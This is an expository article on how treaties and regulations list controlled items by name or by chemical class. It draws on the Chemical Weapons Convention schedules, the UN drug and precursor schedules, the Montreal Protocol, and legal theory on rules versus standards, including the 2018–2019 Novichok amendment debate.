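# Class-based and item-by-item listing of controlled items in treaties and regulation

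## What a control list does and how its entries can be written

A control list is the part of a treaty or statute that identifies the items to which its duties apply. Governments keep such lists for chemical weapons, drugs, industrial pollutants and weapons exports, and several recent laws on artificial intelligence contain something similar. A list can name each item separately, as a list of banned pesticides might name DDT. It can also describe a class, such as every chemical with a certain structure, and so cover items that nobody has made yet. Many lists do both. The choice affects how quickly a list goes out of date, how many harmless items it covers, and how easily people can tell in advance whether the law applies to their activities.

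### How a list carries a duty

Drafters usually put a treaty's obligations in the body and the list of items they cover in an annex. The body refers to "the substances in Schedule I" or "the chemicals in Annex A" and requires states to ban them, license them or report how much of them they make. The parties can then add an entry without changing the body, and many treaties allow a quicker procedure for changing an annex than for changing an article.

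Under this arrangement, much depends on the wording of each entry. If an entry names a single chemical, replacing one atom may produce a chemical that the treaty does not control, even if it is just as dangerous. If the entry adds "and its salts", a dealer cannot avoid the controls by adding acid to turn the chemical into a salt.

The effect of a list also depends on which duty it triggers. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention trigger declarations and inspections, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, points out in *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) that they do not define what a chemical weapon is. A chemical's absence from the schedules therefore does not make it lawful as a weapon. It exempts the chemical only from the checks tied to the schedules, and the treaty has separate declaration and inspection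 rules for plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals.

### The chemistry behind the entries

Chemists describe a family of molecules by its core structure, which is the arrangement of atoms that all members share, and by its substituents, which are the atoms or groups of atoms attached to the core that differ between members. In the chemical weapons schedules, the varying parts are typically alkyl groups, which contain only carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds. A methyl group has one carbon atom, an ethyl group two and a propyl group three. If a core has three open positions and four groups are permitted at each, a drafter can cover up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different chemicals in one line.

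A single chemical can also come in several forms. Many drugs and some weapons agents contain a nitrogen atom that can pick up a hydrogen ion, which lets the molecule form a salt with a negative ion such as chloride. Removing the hydrogen ion gives back the parent chemical, called the free base. The OPCW's scientific advisers see no scientific reason to treat the salt and the free base differently, according to the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Esters are the kind of compound that forms when an acid and an alcohol join and release water. Heroin is an ester of morphine, and the body converts it back into morphine, which is one reason drug laws often mention esters.

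The advisers recommend that an entry for a chemical cover all its stereoisomers and isotopically labelled forms. Stereoisomers have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space, like a left and a right glove. In an isotopically labelled form, a heavier or lighter version of the same element replaces one or more atoms.

Registry numbers do not remove the need for such advice. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a cataloguing body, gives each substance it records a number of up to ten digits; sarin, a nerve agent, has 107-44-8. The digits carry no chemical meaning, and a change of form or purity can lead to a new number. The OPCW counts at least 17 CAS numbers for substances containing the sarin structure. An inspector who searched only for the number printed in the annex could miss substances registered under the others, so the scientific advisers warn against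 relying on CAS numbers alone. Even an entry for one chemical therefore needs a rule about what counts as that chemical.

### Five ways to write an entry

The simplest entry is the named entry, which identifies one item. Phosgene, a choking gas that industry also uses to make plastics, appears in the chemical weapons schedules under its own name and number.

Every other kind is a class entry, which describes a set of items by a shared feature. A structural definition uses what the items are made of. The schedule entry that covers sarin, for example, requires a core containing phosphorus and fluorine, and permits any of four small alkyl groups at one position and an alkyl group of up to ten carbon atoms at another. A technical threshold uses a measured quantity. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, lists certain short-chain chlorinated paraffins only if chlorine makes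 up more than 48 per cent of their weight.

An effect-based definition identifies an item by what it does. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a riot control agent as any unscheduled chemical that can rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects in people, provided the effects pass soon after exposure ends. The United Kingdom's blanket ban on psychoactive substances also defines them by effect. Such definitions can cover items that no single structural formula describes, such as oleoresin capsicum, a pepper extract that is a mixture of compounds. It was one of 17 chemicals that the OPCW's advisers found to fit the riot control definition, but they had to compare 60 candidates with the definition to identify them.

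A similarity test controls an unlisted item because it resembles a listed one. United States federal drug law applies such a test to substances meant for human consumption, controlling those that are substantially similar in both structure and effect to certain listed drugs. A similarity test differs from a rule that only permits officials to add similar items to a list. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a close structural relationship to a listed chemical is among the grounds for adding a new entry, but the similar chemical is not on a schedule until the states add it.

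Drafters can join these forms in a hybrid listing, which sets a general definition or criterion beside a list of named items.

### Missing too much and catching too much

A control list can be under-inclusive, omitting items that present the hazard it is meant to control, or over-inclusive, covering items that do not present that hazard. Reducing one of these errors often increases the other.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible substances are hazardous. A regulator can list 20 of the hazardous ones by name or adopt a single class entry that covers 200 substances, 90 of them hazardous.

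| | Substances covered | Hazardous substances missed | Harmless substances caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 named entries | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| One class entry | 200 | 10 | 110 |

Let *m* be the cost of one miss and *c* the cost of one wrongful catch. The errors of the named list cost 80*m*, and those of the class entry cost 10*m* + 110*c*. The class entry therefore costs less only if

10*m* + 110*c* < 80*m*,

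which simplifies to 110*c* < 70*m*, or *m*/*c* > 110/70 ≈ 1.57. A miss has to be more than about 1.6 times as costly as a wrongful catch. If the two are equally costly, the named list is better, with 80 errors against 120. If a miss is ten times as costly, the class entry is much better: its errors cost 210*c*, against 800*c* for the named list.

Two changes to the example would each lower the break-even ratio. If the regulator can identify 60 of the harmless substances and exempt them, the wrongful catches fall to 50 and the ratio to 50/70, or about 0.7, so the class entry would be the better choice even if a miss were somewhat less harmful than a wrongful catch. The ratio also falls, even without those exemptions, if chemists invent another 1,000 substances, hazardous and harmless in the same proportions, and nobody updates the named list. The list then misses 180 hazardous substances,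 while the class entry misses 20 and catches 220 harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 220/160, or about 1.4. The main arithmetical argument for class entries is that their advantage grows as new variants appear, provided that the class fits the new variants as well as it fitted the old ones.

The example treats all misses as equal, but missing a hazardous substance that nobody makes does no harm. The harm from wrongly including a substance also depends on the duty the list imposes. It may be an hour of paperwork if the list only requires a report, or a prison sentence if the list defines a crime, so wording that is tolerable for a reporting rule may be far too broad for a criminal law.

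### When detail is worth writing in advance

Writing and applying a list both take effort. Legal scholars have studied this effort mostly as a choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what the law requires, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of the content to whoever judges the case afterwards. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) is an early economic treatment of this choice. Ehrlich and Posner held that legislatures should choose based on total cost, and they expected rules to be more common where the conduct is much the same from case to case, as Fon and Parisi report in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*. More recently, Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) have argued that this division leaves out a third form, the catalog, which specifically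 enumerates what it covers.

Louis Kaplow's version of the theory bears most directly on control lists. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), illustrates the difference with hazardous substances. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide after a release whether the substance qualified. Kaplow treats the difference as a matter of degree, so even a partial list or a statement of the criteria makes a law more like a rule.

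Breadth and vagueness are separate properties of an entry, so an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other. For the same reason, the distinction between named and class entries does not match the one between rules and standards. A structural definition may cover thousands of chemicals and still be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because a chemist can work out which ones it covers before anybody acts. A technical threshold is also a rule, at least where people can measure the quantity reliably. Effect-based definitions and similarity tests are closer to standards, since someone may have to run experiments or hear expert witnesses before the answer is known.

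Kaplow gives most weight to how often the same situation comes up, because the extra cost of writing a rule is paid once and the savings return every time somebody consults it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it costs $100,000 to study a solvent and write an entry for it, and that the entry saves each business $50 in advice. The entry pays for itself after 2,000 businesses have used it. Kaplow's own examples are dry cleaning and automotive fluids, where many small firms handle the same few substances and few of them could work out the environmental effects themselves. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study may be a waste. Frequency here means the number of people who have to decide what to do, which may be enormous even if almost no cases reach court. This seems to favour a mixed list that names the substances thousands of people handle and covers the rest with a general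 description.

Kaplow notes an exception where people are trying to get round the law, as in tax evasion, because detail given in advance may help them do it. This matters for control lists because dishonest manufacturers can use the same list of names that helps honest ones comply to work out what to alter.

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) gives the most useful account of how to judge whether a rule's detail is any good. Diver wants a rule's words to have a clear and agreed meaning, the rule to be easy to apply, and its results to match its purpose. He imagines a regulator who wants to retire airline pilots when the risk of keeping them outweighs the benefit. "No flying after the sixtieth birthday" is clear, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones keep flying. "No pilot who poses an unreasonable risk" seems to match the purpose, but different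 officials will interpret it differently. A set of tables combining factors such as age, blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use.

Exceptions raise the same three problems again. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts healthy pilots, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test of lifting weights and running five miles is clear but largely irrelevant. Exempting the 60 harmless substances in the example above was easy only because the example assumed that the regulator could already identify them.

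Diver also doubts that vague wording cures over- and under-inclusion. A precise text contains these errors from the time it is drafted, whereas a vague text that looks well matched to its purpose produces them later, when people misread it. He expects prohibitions to need clearer wording than licensing criteria, because prohibitions have to guide the public and licensing criteria mainly guide the officials who issue licences.

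The remaining difficulty is change. Fon and Parisi build it into a model in which the lawmaker chooses a level of detail *s* to maximise

*N* · *V*(*s*, *ω*) − *F*(*s*) − *N* · *C*(*s*).

Here *N* is how often people apply the law, *V* its value each time, *ω* the speed at which it goes out of date, *F* the one-off cost of writing it and *C* the cost of each adjudication. (The full model has further terms, including the difficulty of getting the parties to agree, which raises *F*.) The lawmaker should add detail until the gain from a little more, summed over all *N* uses, equals the extra cost of writing it. More frequent use therefore calls for more detail, which is Kaplow's result, and faster change calls for less. When both increase together, the model does not determine in general whether to add detail. This is a problem for drug control, because a busy drug market whose products change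 every few months has both features.

The model also places all laws on one scale from vague to detailed, but structural definitions don't fit that scale well. They can be exact down to the carbon atom and still cover chemicals that nobody has made, so they should become outdated more slowly than an equally exact list of names. They still become outdated when somebody finds a hazardous chemical with a different core.

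Reaching agreement should be the greatest burden in drafting a treaty. Diver expects rulemaking bodies with many members to favour open-ended wording, because it lets them adopt a text without settling the hard cases. He was writing about legislatures and commissions, but a conference of states is even larger and more divided. This is only a tendency, since the states that negotiated the chemical weapons schedules agreed on how many carbon atoms an alkyl group may have.

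## How the United Nations drug schedules name substances one at a time

Three United Nations treaties govern international drug control, and they list nearly all substances by name. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, among other drugs. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers stimulants, hallucinogens and sedatives. The 1988 convention against illicit traffic covers precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states that meets in Vienna, must vote on any addition to these lists.

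### From first report to legal control

MDMB-FUBINACA, a laboratory-made chemical with cannabis-like effects, came under international control eleven years after it was first reported. The early-warning service of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which collects reports of new drugs from around the world, received the first report in 2015, and detections rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the substance in October 2025, and WHO announced in January 2026 that it recommended control, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026). The Commission agreed in March 2026. The UN Secretary-General notified governments on 29 May, and the controls took effect 180 days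 later, on 25 November.

At the same meeting, the WHO committee reviewed two nitazenes, which are very potent synthetic opioids. Controls on those two began on 29 May because a decision under the 1961 convention binds a state as soon as it receives the notice, whereas the 1971 and 1988 conventions allow 180 days. Moving from expert review to legal control therefore took about seven months for the nitazenes and thirteen for MDMB-FUBINACA. Most of the eleven years passed before the review began, so an earlier review would have saved far more time than a quicker vote.

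A government or WHO can start the process by notifying the Secretary-General, who passes the notice to all governments for comment. WHO then applies a legal test. Under the 1961 convention, it has to find that the substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already in Schedule I or II, or is convertible into such a drug. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's assessment settles the medical and scientific questions, but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The United Nations' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (1999) reproduces both provisions.

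The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts, reviews precursors. It must find that illicit drug makers frequently use the chemical and that the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough to call for international action. It must also consider the chemical's lawful uses and how easily people could replace it. The Commission then needs a two-thirds majority to add the chemical to one of the convention's two tables.

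### What a name already covers

A named entry in these treaties covers slightly more than the chemical it names. The 1988 tables also cover the salts of every listed substance except hydrochloric and sulphuric acid (United Nations, 2024). Without that exception, they would cover table salt, which is a salt of hydrochloric acid.

Schedule I of the 1961 convention also covers the isomers, esters, ethers and salts of the drugs it lists, according to a United Nations (1966) note. (Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, and an ether joins two carbon groups through an oxygen atom.) In effect, each name comes with a small structural definition, so a new ester of morphine is controlled without any review or vote. The clause excludes esters and ethers that appear in another schedule. Codeine, an ether of morphine that many countries use in ordinary medicines, is therefore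 subject to the lighter controls of Schedule II.

The 1971 convention covers salts but has no general clause for esters and ethers. In 1998 WHO recommended adding a phrase on stereoisomers to the convention's Schedule I, mainly to make explicit how people already read the schedule.

### Sixteen votes on two families of precursors

The Commission came closest to listing a class on 19 March 2024, when it added two groups of near-identical chemicals to Table I of the 1988 convention. The first group was P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters. All nine can be used to make P-2-P, a listed precursor of amphetamine and methamphetamine. Combining the acid with a different alcohol gives a different ester, so a trafficker who loses access to one ester has several others to choose from.

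INCB's *Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board* (2023) sets out the case for control. Authorities had known of incidents with the acid since 2012 and with its methyl ester since 2016, and both kinds of incident had become more common after the Commission listed three earlier substitutes. In June 2023 INCB opened the process for these two chemicals and for seven more esters that it expected traffickers to try next. A seizure of one of the seven, the ethyl ester, was reported in August, but no seizures of the other six had been reported.

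The treaty's test of frequent use was an obstacle because INCB found frequent use only for the acid and the methyl ester. It argued that the others were direct substitutes that traffickers could process with the same technology. It also found no known lawful use for any of the nine beyond small amounts for research. INCB said it proposed all nine together to prevent "an instant shift" to the remaining esters, and it cited Commission resolution 65/3, adopted in March 2022, as its authority for doing so.

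The second group concerned MDMA (ecstasy). The Commission had listed another acid and its methyl ester in 2019, and traffickers had moved to the ethyl ester by 2021. In a companion notification (2023), INCB proposed controls on the ethyl ester and on the same six larger esters as in the first group. Again, nobody had reported seizing any of the six.

Delegates voted on every chemical separately, nine times for the first group and seven for the second. CND Blog's *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)*, an unofficial record of the meeting, gives a result of 50 to 0 with no abstentions for each of the nine chemicals in the first group and for each vote it logs in the second. The Commission treated the layout of the entry as a separate question, which it could settle under its ordinary rules of procedure. INCB had proposed a footnote, and the table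 now reads "P-2-P methyl glycidic acid ('BMK glycidic acid') and selected esters", with a footnote that names all eight esters, so the entry is a closed list even though its main line looks like a class entry.

Those eight are all the esters the acid can form with alkyl groups of one to four carbon atoms. A structural definition could have covered them in one line, and could also have covered esters with larger alkyl groups, which the footnote leaves out. National law can be broader. The United States Drug Enforcement Administration's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical* (2025) proposed to control the acid "and its esters" without listing the esters individually.

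Two states that had voted in favour complained afterwards. Guatemala said that some of the substances did not meet the treaty's requirements, that only a "scientific opinion" supported including them, and that each addition makes the conventions harder to implement. Russia said it had no evidence of trafficking on its territory in any of the sixteen substances and pointed out that frequent use was one of the criteria. Belgium thought the Commission was already falling behind, with three new chemicals appearing for each one it listed. The United States called the approach innovative and said the Commission had the authority to use it.

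Guatemala had the better argument on the plain wording. The extension was tolerable because controlling chemicals that have no lawful trade burdens hardly anybody. India pointed out that the fentanyl precursors listed on the same day have pharmaceutical uses. The same shortcut would be riskier for those chemicals.

### The pace of listing

In late 2024 UNODC was monitoring 1,259 new psychoactive substances, reported by 147 countries and territories, according to CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024). UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) puts the total at 1,444 by March 2026. The count grew by 185 over that period, while the Commission added nine drugs to the schedules, one of them an established medicine.

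| Commission session | Drugs added | Nitazenes among them |
|---|---:|---|
| March 2024 | 5 | Butonitazene |
| March 2025 | 6 | Protonitazepyne, metonitazepyne, etonitazepipne, N-desethyl isotonitazene |
| March 2026 | 3 | Isotonitazepyne, N-desethyl etonitazene |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 come from WHO (2025) and WHO (2026). Protonitazepyne, metonitazepyne and isotonitazepyne differ only in having a propyl, methyl or isopropyl group at one position, yet isotonitazepyne needed a separate review and vote a year after the other two. The United Kingdom, by contrast, controls nitazenes through a generic definition.

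The gap between 1,444 and nine overstates the problem because the UNODC total is cumulative and includes substances that the Commission has since listed and others that laboratories have rarely seen. UNODC asks states to give priority to the most harmful and widespread substances. The figures for precursors are harder to discount. According to INCB, governments reported 147 chemicals in more than 500 incidents, and under 15 per cent of those chemicals were under international control.

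The agenda for WHO's review of 19 to 22 October 2026 followed the same pattern. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) includes another nitazene, etomethazene, and ethylbromazolam, a close relative of the sedative bromazolam, which the Commission had listed in 2024. It also includes cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, which are orphines, a different opioid family that a class entry for nitazenes would not have covered. In December 2026, before any UN vote on these two, the European Union decided to ban both by name, as the European Commission's *Commission decides to ban two harmful new synthetic opioids* (2026) announced.

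Provisional control can reduce some of the delay while still listing substances by name. The 1961 and 1971 conventions both provide for it, and a speaker at the 2024 discussion urged states to explore it, though the treaties contain few details of how it would work.

### The case for naming each substance

Close chemical relatives can differ considerably in their effects, and reviewing each one separately can reveal this. When WHO examined ephedrine in 1998, it recommended control of one form and of the mixture that contains it, but not of the mirror-image form, which is much less potent. Separate review also keeps reviewers from recommending control without enough evidence on the substance itself. In 2014 WHO's committee declined to recommend control of the stimulant 4-MEC because it had too little data on dependence, abuse and public health risks. A recommendation to control the drug came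 before the Commission only in 2016 (United Nations, 2016), so the wait for better evidence left it without international controls for two more years.

Individual review also lets the Commission match the controls to each drug. The 1971 convention has four schedules of differing strictness, and a class entry would put strong and weak members of a family in the same schedule.

Listing drugs by name is easier for poorly equipped laboratories, because their chemists can compare a seized powder with a reference sample of the listed drug. With a class entry, they may have to work out the structure of an unfamiliar molecule and then decide whether it fits the definition. Names also give police and courts in different countries a common list, which helps when one state asks another for evidence or extradition. But a short list can leave police unable to act against drugs that are not on it. Indonesia's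 representative told the 2024 meeting that its authorities face this problem, since Indonesian law also lists drugs one at a time. The country tries to list new substances quickly, and its health ministry can often add one within a month.

The last argument for named entries is that a state joining the treaty knows what it has agreed to prohibit, and its duties grow only when the Commission votes. Most states consent to these additions only indirectly, because the Commission's 53 members decide for more than 180 parties. The 1971 convention partly addresses this by letting a party give notice, within the 180 days, that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls to a new substance.

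### Whether the treaties would permit a class entry

In 1997, Spain asked the Commission to extend Schedules I and II of the 1971 convention to the isomers, esters and ethers of every listed substance, and to any modified version with similar effects. Spain argued that traffickers were escaping punishment by altering listed molecules, and that a global rule would stop the trade from moving to countries with weaker laws. Bulgaria, Tunisia and Turkey supported the proposal.

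WHO advised against the collective extension. It said the extension "may contradict" the convention's procedure, which requires WHO to evaluate individual substances, and that parties might disagree about what the new wording covered. WHO also expected harm to legitimate industry and research. It suggested that countries with a problem could use their own laws to apply criminal penalties to certain dealings in such substances, without the licensing and paperwork that international scheduling brings.

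The Netherlands warned that the proposal could add hundreds of thousands of substances to the schedules. It considered the proposal a change to the convention itself, which would need the formal amendment procedure. China objected that the chemical relatives of a listed drug do not all have the same potential for dependence and abuse.

The wording supports the Netherlands' position. The scheduling provisions of all three conventions refer to "the substance" in the singular and require findings about it. The ester and ether clause in the 1961 convention shows that states can accept class wording, but the negotiators put that clause in the original treaty, so it does not prove that the Commission could add a similar one by vote. The objections are strongest against Spain's similarity test, because nobody could have counted the substances it covered, let alone evaluated them. They are weaker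 against a short structural definition, because WHO or INCB could assess every chemical within it. The 2024 votes suggest that the Commission can list such a group if it names and votes on each member. An open-ended class would probably need a treaty amendment.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also lists substances by name and generally covers their isomers. A new chemical stays outside the phase-out until the parties amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A 1999 amendment added bromochloromethane, and a 2016 amendment added eighteen hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. The parties have asked governments to report new unlisted chemicals that might harm the ozone layer, and have asked a scientific panel to estimate the damage unlisted chemicals could do.

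This procedure is slower than a vote in Vienna, which binds states without ratification. Even so, listing substances by name probably suits the ozone treaty better than the drug treaties. A trafficker can switch to another ester within weeks, while a refrigerant maker needs years to develop a product and build a plant for it. The refrigerant maker also sells openly to customers who need to know what they are buying.

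## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines families by chemical structure

The Chemical Weapons Convention has always had entries that cover a whole family of chemicals, including members that nobody has made. The drug treaties mostly lack such entries. The convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its ban on chemical weapons does not depend on the lists, so the drafters could tolerate some gaps in them.

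### A ban that does not depend on the lists

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its toxic effects and intended purpose. Article II covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Diplomats and lawyers call this definition the general purpose criterion. A chemical counts as toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

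The treaty defines chemical weapons by listing four kinds of permitted purpose for toxic chemicals and forbidding all others, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in a discussion of chlorine. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A new way of using a poison as a weapon is therefore illegal even if no negotiator foresaw it. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and a waterworks may keep tonnes of it, but the same gas in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon.

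Intention is hard to prove, but inspectors can check the condition about types and quantities. If a laboratory says it is doing medical research but holds far more of a nerve agent than any such research could use, the stock fails the condition.

Article II mentions the schedules only after the general definition, in a bracketed sentence explaining that they list the toxic chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures". OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* concludes that any chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon, whether or not a schedule mentions it. The convention is therefore a hybrid that uses a general definition for the prohibition and lists for routine checks.

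If a chemical is not on the schedules, states do not have to report their yearly work with it, and inspectors do not routinely visit the laboratories that handle it. States must declare all transfers of scheduled chemicals, and they may send Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty only if the recipient certifies their end use and pledges not to pass them on, according to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. But some duties also apply to unlisted chemicals. Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes plants designed since 1946 to make any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no lawful use above one tonne a year, though it excludes plants with a capacity below one tonne.

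The lists are still needed alongside a general definition. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, asks how anyone responsible for compliance is supposed to know what a chemical is for. A customs officer can have the contents of a drum analysed, but the analysis won't reveal what the buyer intends to do with them. The schedules give officials a test they can apply before anyone misuses a chemical.

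### Where the treaty uses families

The three schedules sort chemicals by risk and by lawful use. According to the guidelines reproduced in OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential to become them, and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene.

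Open-ended families appear only in Schedules 1 and 2. Each of the 17 entries in Schedule 3 names a single chemical. This division is sensible, whatever the negotiators' reasons for it. Few people have a lawful use for Schedule 1 chemicals, so a broad entry there burdens hardly anyone. A broad entry in Schedule 3, however, could cover chemicals that factories ship every day.

Some groups in Schedule 1 are lists of individual chemicals rather than class entries. The entry for sulfur mustards, which are blister agents, covers only the nine chemicals named under its collective title, much like the footnote of esters that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted in 2024.

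The guidelines also help to explain how states can list chemicals that do not yet exist. A close structural relative of a listed chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 if it "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties", so an expectation based on structure can be enough. Under the UN precursor treaty, by contrast, the test is whether traffickers already use a chemical frequently, which an unmade chemical cannot meet.

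### The parts of a family entry

The first entry in Schedule 1, 1A1, reads "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates". The last word names the fixed core, the arrangement around phosphorus and fluorine that every member shares. The two uses of "alkyl" mark the variable positions, and the brackets list the groups allowed in each. One position takes methyl, ethyl, or either straight-chain (n-Pr) or branched (i-Pr) propyl. The other takes any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, including those that form a ring.

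The entry then names sarin and soman as examples. Removing them would not change what the entry covers, but they help readers who recognise "sarin" but not "phosphonofluoridate".

Chemists draw such a family as a Markush structure, a diagram of the core with a letter at each position that varies. Patent lawyers use the same device. Drug companies commonly claim a large family of related molecules to stop a competitor from selling a slightly altered version, as Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020) point out in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*. The treaty's drafters used the method for much the same purpose, to cover near copies.

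Where an entry gives a choice of alkyl groups at two positions, every combination is on the schedule unless the entry expressly exempts it, according to the OPCW's guide to the schedules. A few entries contain exemptions. Schedule 2 includes a family of precursors called the dialkyl aminoethanols but exempts the member with two methyl groups and the member with two ethyl groups, presumably because industry uses them widely. Another entry, 2B4, exempts the insecticide fonofos. Exempting a chemical by name corrects over-inclusion without narrowing the rest of the family, but drafters can only do this for chemicals they already know about.

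Entry 2B4 is also among the broadest on the schedules. It requires one of the four small alkyl groups on a phosphorus atom and allows almost any other group on that atom, as long as it is not attached through carbon. Kelle counts it among several entries that have no upper limit on the number of chemicals they cover.

### Counting the members

Other families are small enough to count by hand. Entry 2B10, also in Schedule 2, covers "N,N-Dialkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr) aminoethyl-2-chlorides" and the salts they form by gaining a hydrogen ion. Each of the two alkyl positions can be any of the four listed groups.

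Four choices at each of two positions would give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations if the order mattered. It does not matter here, because "N,N" means that both groups are attached to the same nitrogen atom. A molecule with methyl and ethyl is the same molecule as one with ethyl and methyl. Of the 16 ordered combinations, 4 have the same group twice and 12 have two different groups. The 12 are really 6 molecules counted twice, so the total is 4 + 6 = 10. In general, *k* permitted groups at two interchangeable positions give

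*k*(*k* + 1)/2

molecules.

Each of the ten can exist as different salts or with heavier isotopes in place of some atoms. In *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*, Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) report 84 known chemicals in the family, including these variants, and chemists could make others. In their 2020 article, they found nine catalogued variants of one member.

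Costanzi and colleagues put the membership of entry 1A1 at more than two million chemicals. Most of these have a ring somewhere in the larger group or differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. In another calculation, Kelle gives a figure of 879 alkyl groups with one to ten carbon atoms and no rings. Combined with the four small groups at the other position, these yield only 4 × 879 = 3,516 molecules. The phrase "incl. cycloalkyl" therefore greatly enlarges the entry.

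From 1997 to the end of 2023, states declared only 2,236 scheduled chemicals under all three schedules, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page published by India's national authority for the convention. The OPCW's online database has 35,942 scheduled chemicals, which is still less than 2 per cent of the estimated number of chemicals covered by entry 1A1.

The entry is useful in practice because it covers the few substitutes that a weapons maker might actually try, without the drafters having to guess which ones those will be. Most of its two million chemicals may never interest a weapons maker, so the total does not measure how much protection the entry gives. It does not measure over-inclusion either, because listing a chemical that nobody makes burdens no one, even if it turns out to be harmless.

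### The Novichok amendment

The schedules stayed the same for 23 years, until member states added nerve agents from the Novichok group, a set of families developed in the Soviet Union during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew of the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not ask the negotiators to list them, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. Secrecy is thus another source of under-inclusion, because a public list cannot cover a hazard that its drafters are unwilling to describe.

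On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and accused Russia, which denied involvement. In late June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The convention's schedules did not list the agent, but the attack still violated the convention because its general definition of a chemical weapon already covered it.

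Delegates in The Hague soon began to discuss the schedules. Guatemala asked in April whether the incident might require an amendment, and the OPCW's Director-General asked the scientific advisers to review new nerve agents. There was already a wider case for revision. In July *The Chemical Universe*, a presentation for diplomats by Tang, Timperley and colleagues (2018), put forward advice that states consider reviewing the schedules because chemistry and its industry had changed so much in 25 years. In such a review, states would have considered which chemicals to remove or move to another schedule, as well as which to add.

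The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal covering two large families of chemicals. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) dates it to 16 October 2018. Russia submitted a rival five-part proposal on 30 November. Two parts overlapped with the joint proposal but were much narrower, and the other three covered different chemicals.

The size of the difference comes out in Kelle's figures. The joint proposal permitted groups of up to ten carbon atoms at each of four variable positions. Two of the positions could also hold a plain hydrogen atom, which gives 880 choices at each if one ignores rings. The other two positions share a nitrogen atom, so the formula used for entry 2B10 applies again, with 879 groups instead of four:

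879 × 880/2 = 386,760.

Multiplying by 880 twice gives about 300 billion structures. Russia's two overlapping parts allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven chemicals in all.

Russia objected that some members of the larger families might have relatively low toxicity. That may well be true, but it is less of a reason to reject the proposal, because the OPCW's advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichok agents. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, are also exempt from the declaration and inspection duties. Other critics of both proposals, including academic researchers, objected that even these entries missed some agents.

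The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of the proposal's five parts did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. States then had 90 days to object to each decision. Russia objected to the first and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the yearly conference of all the parties.

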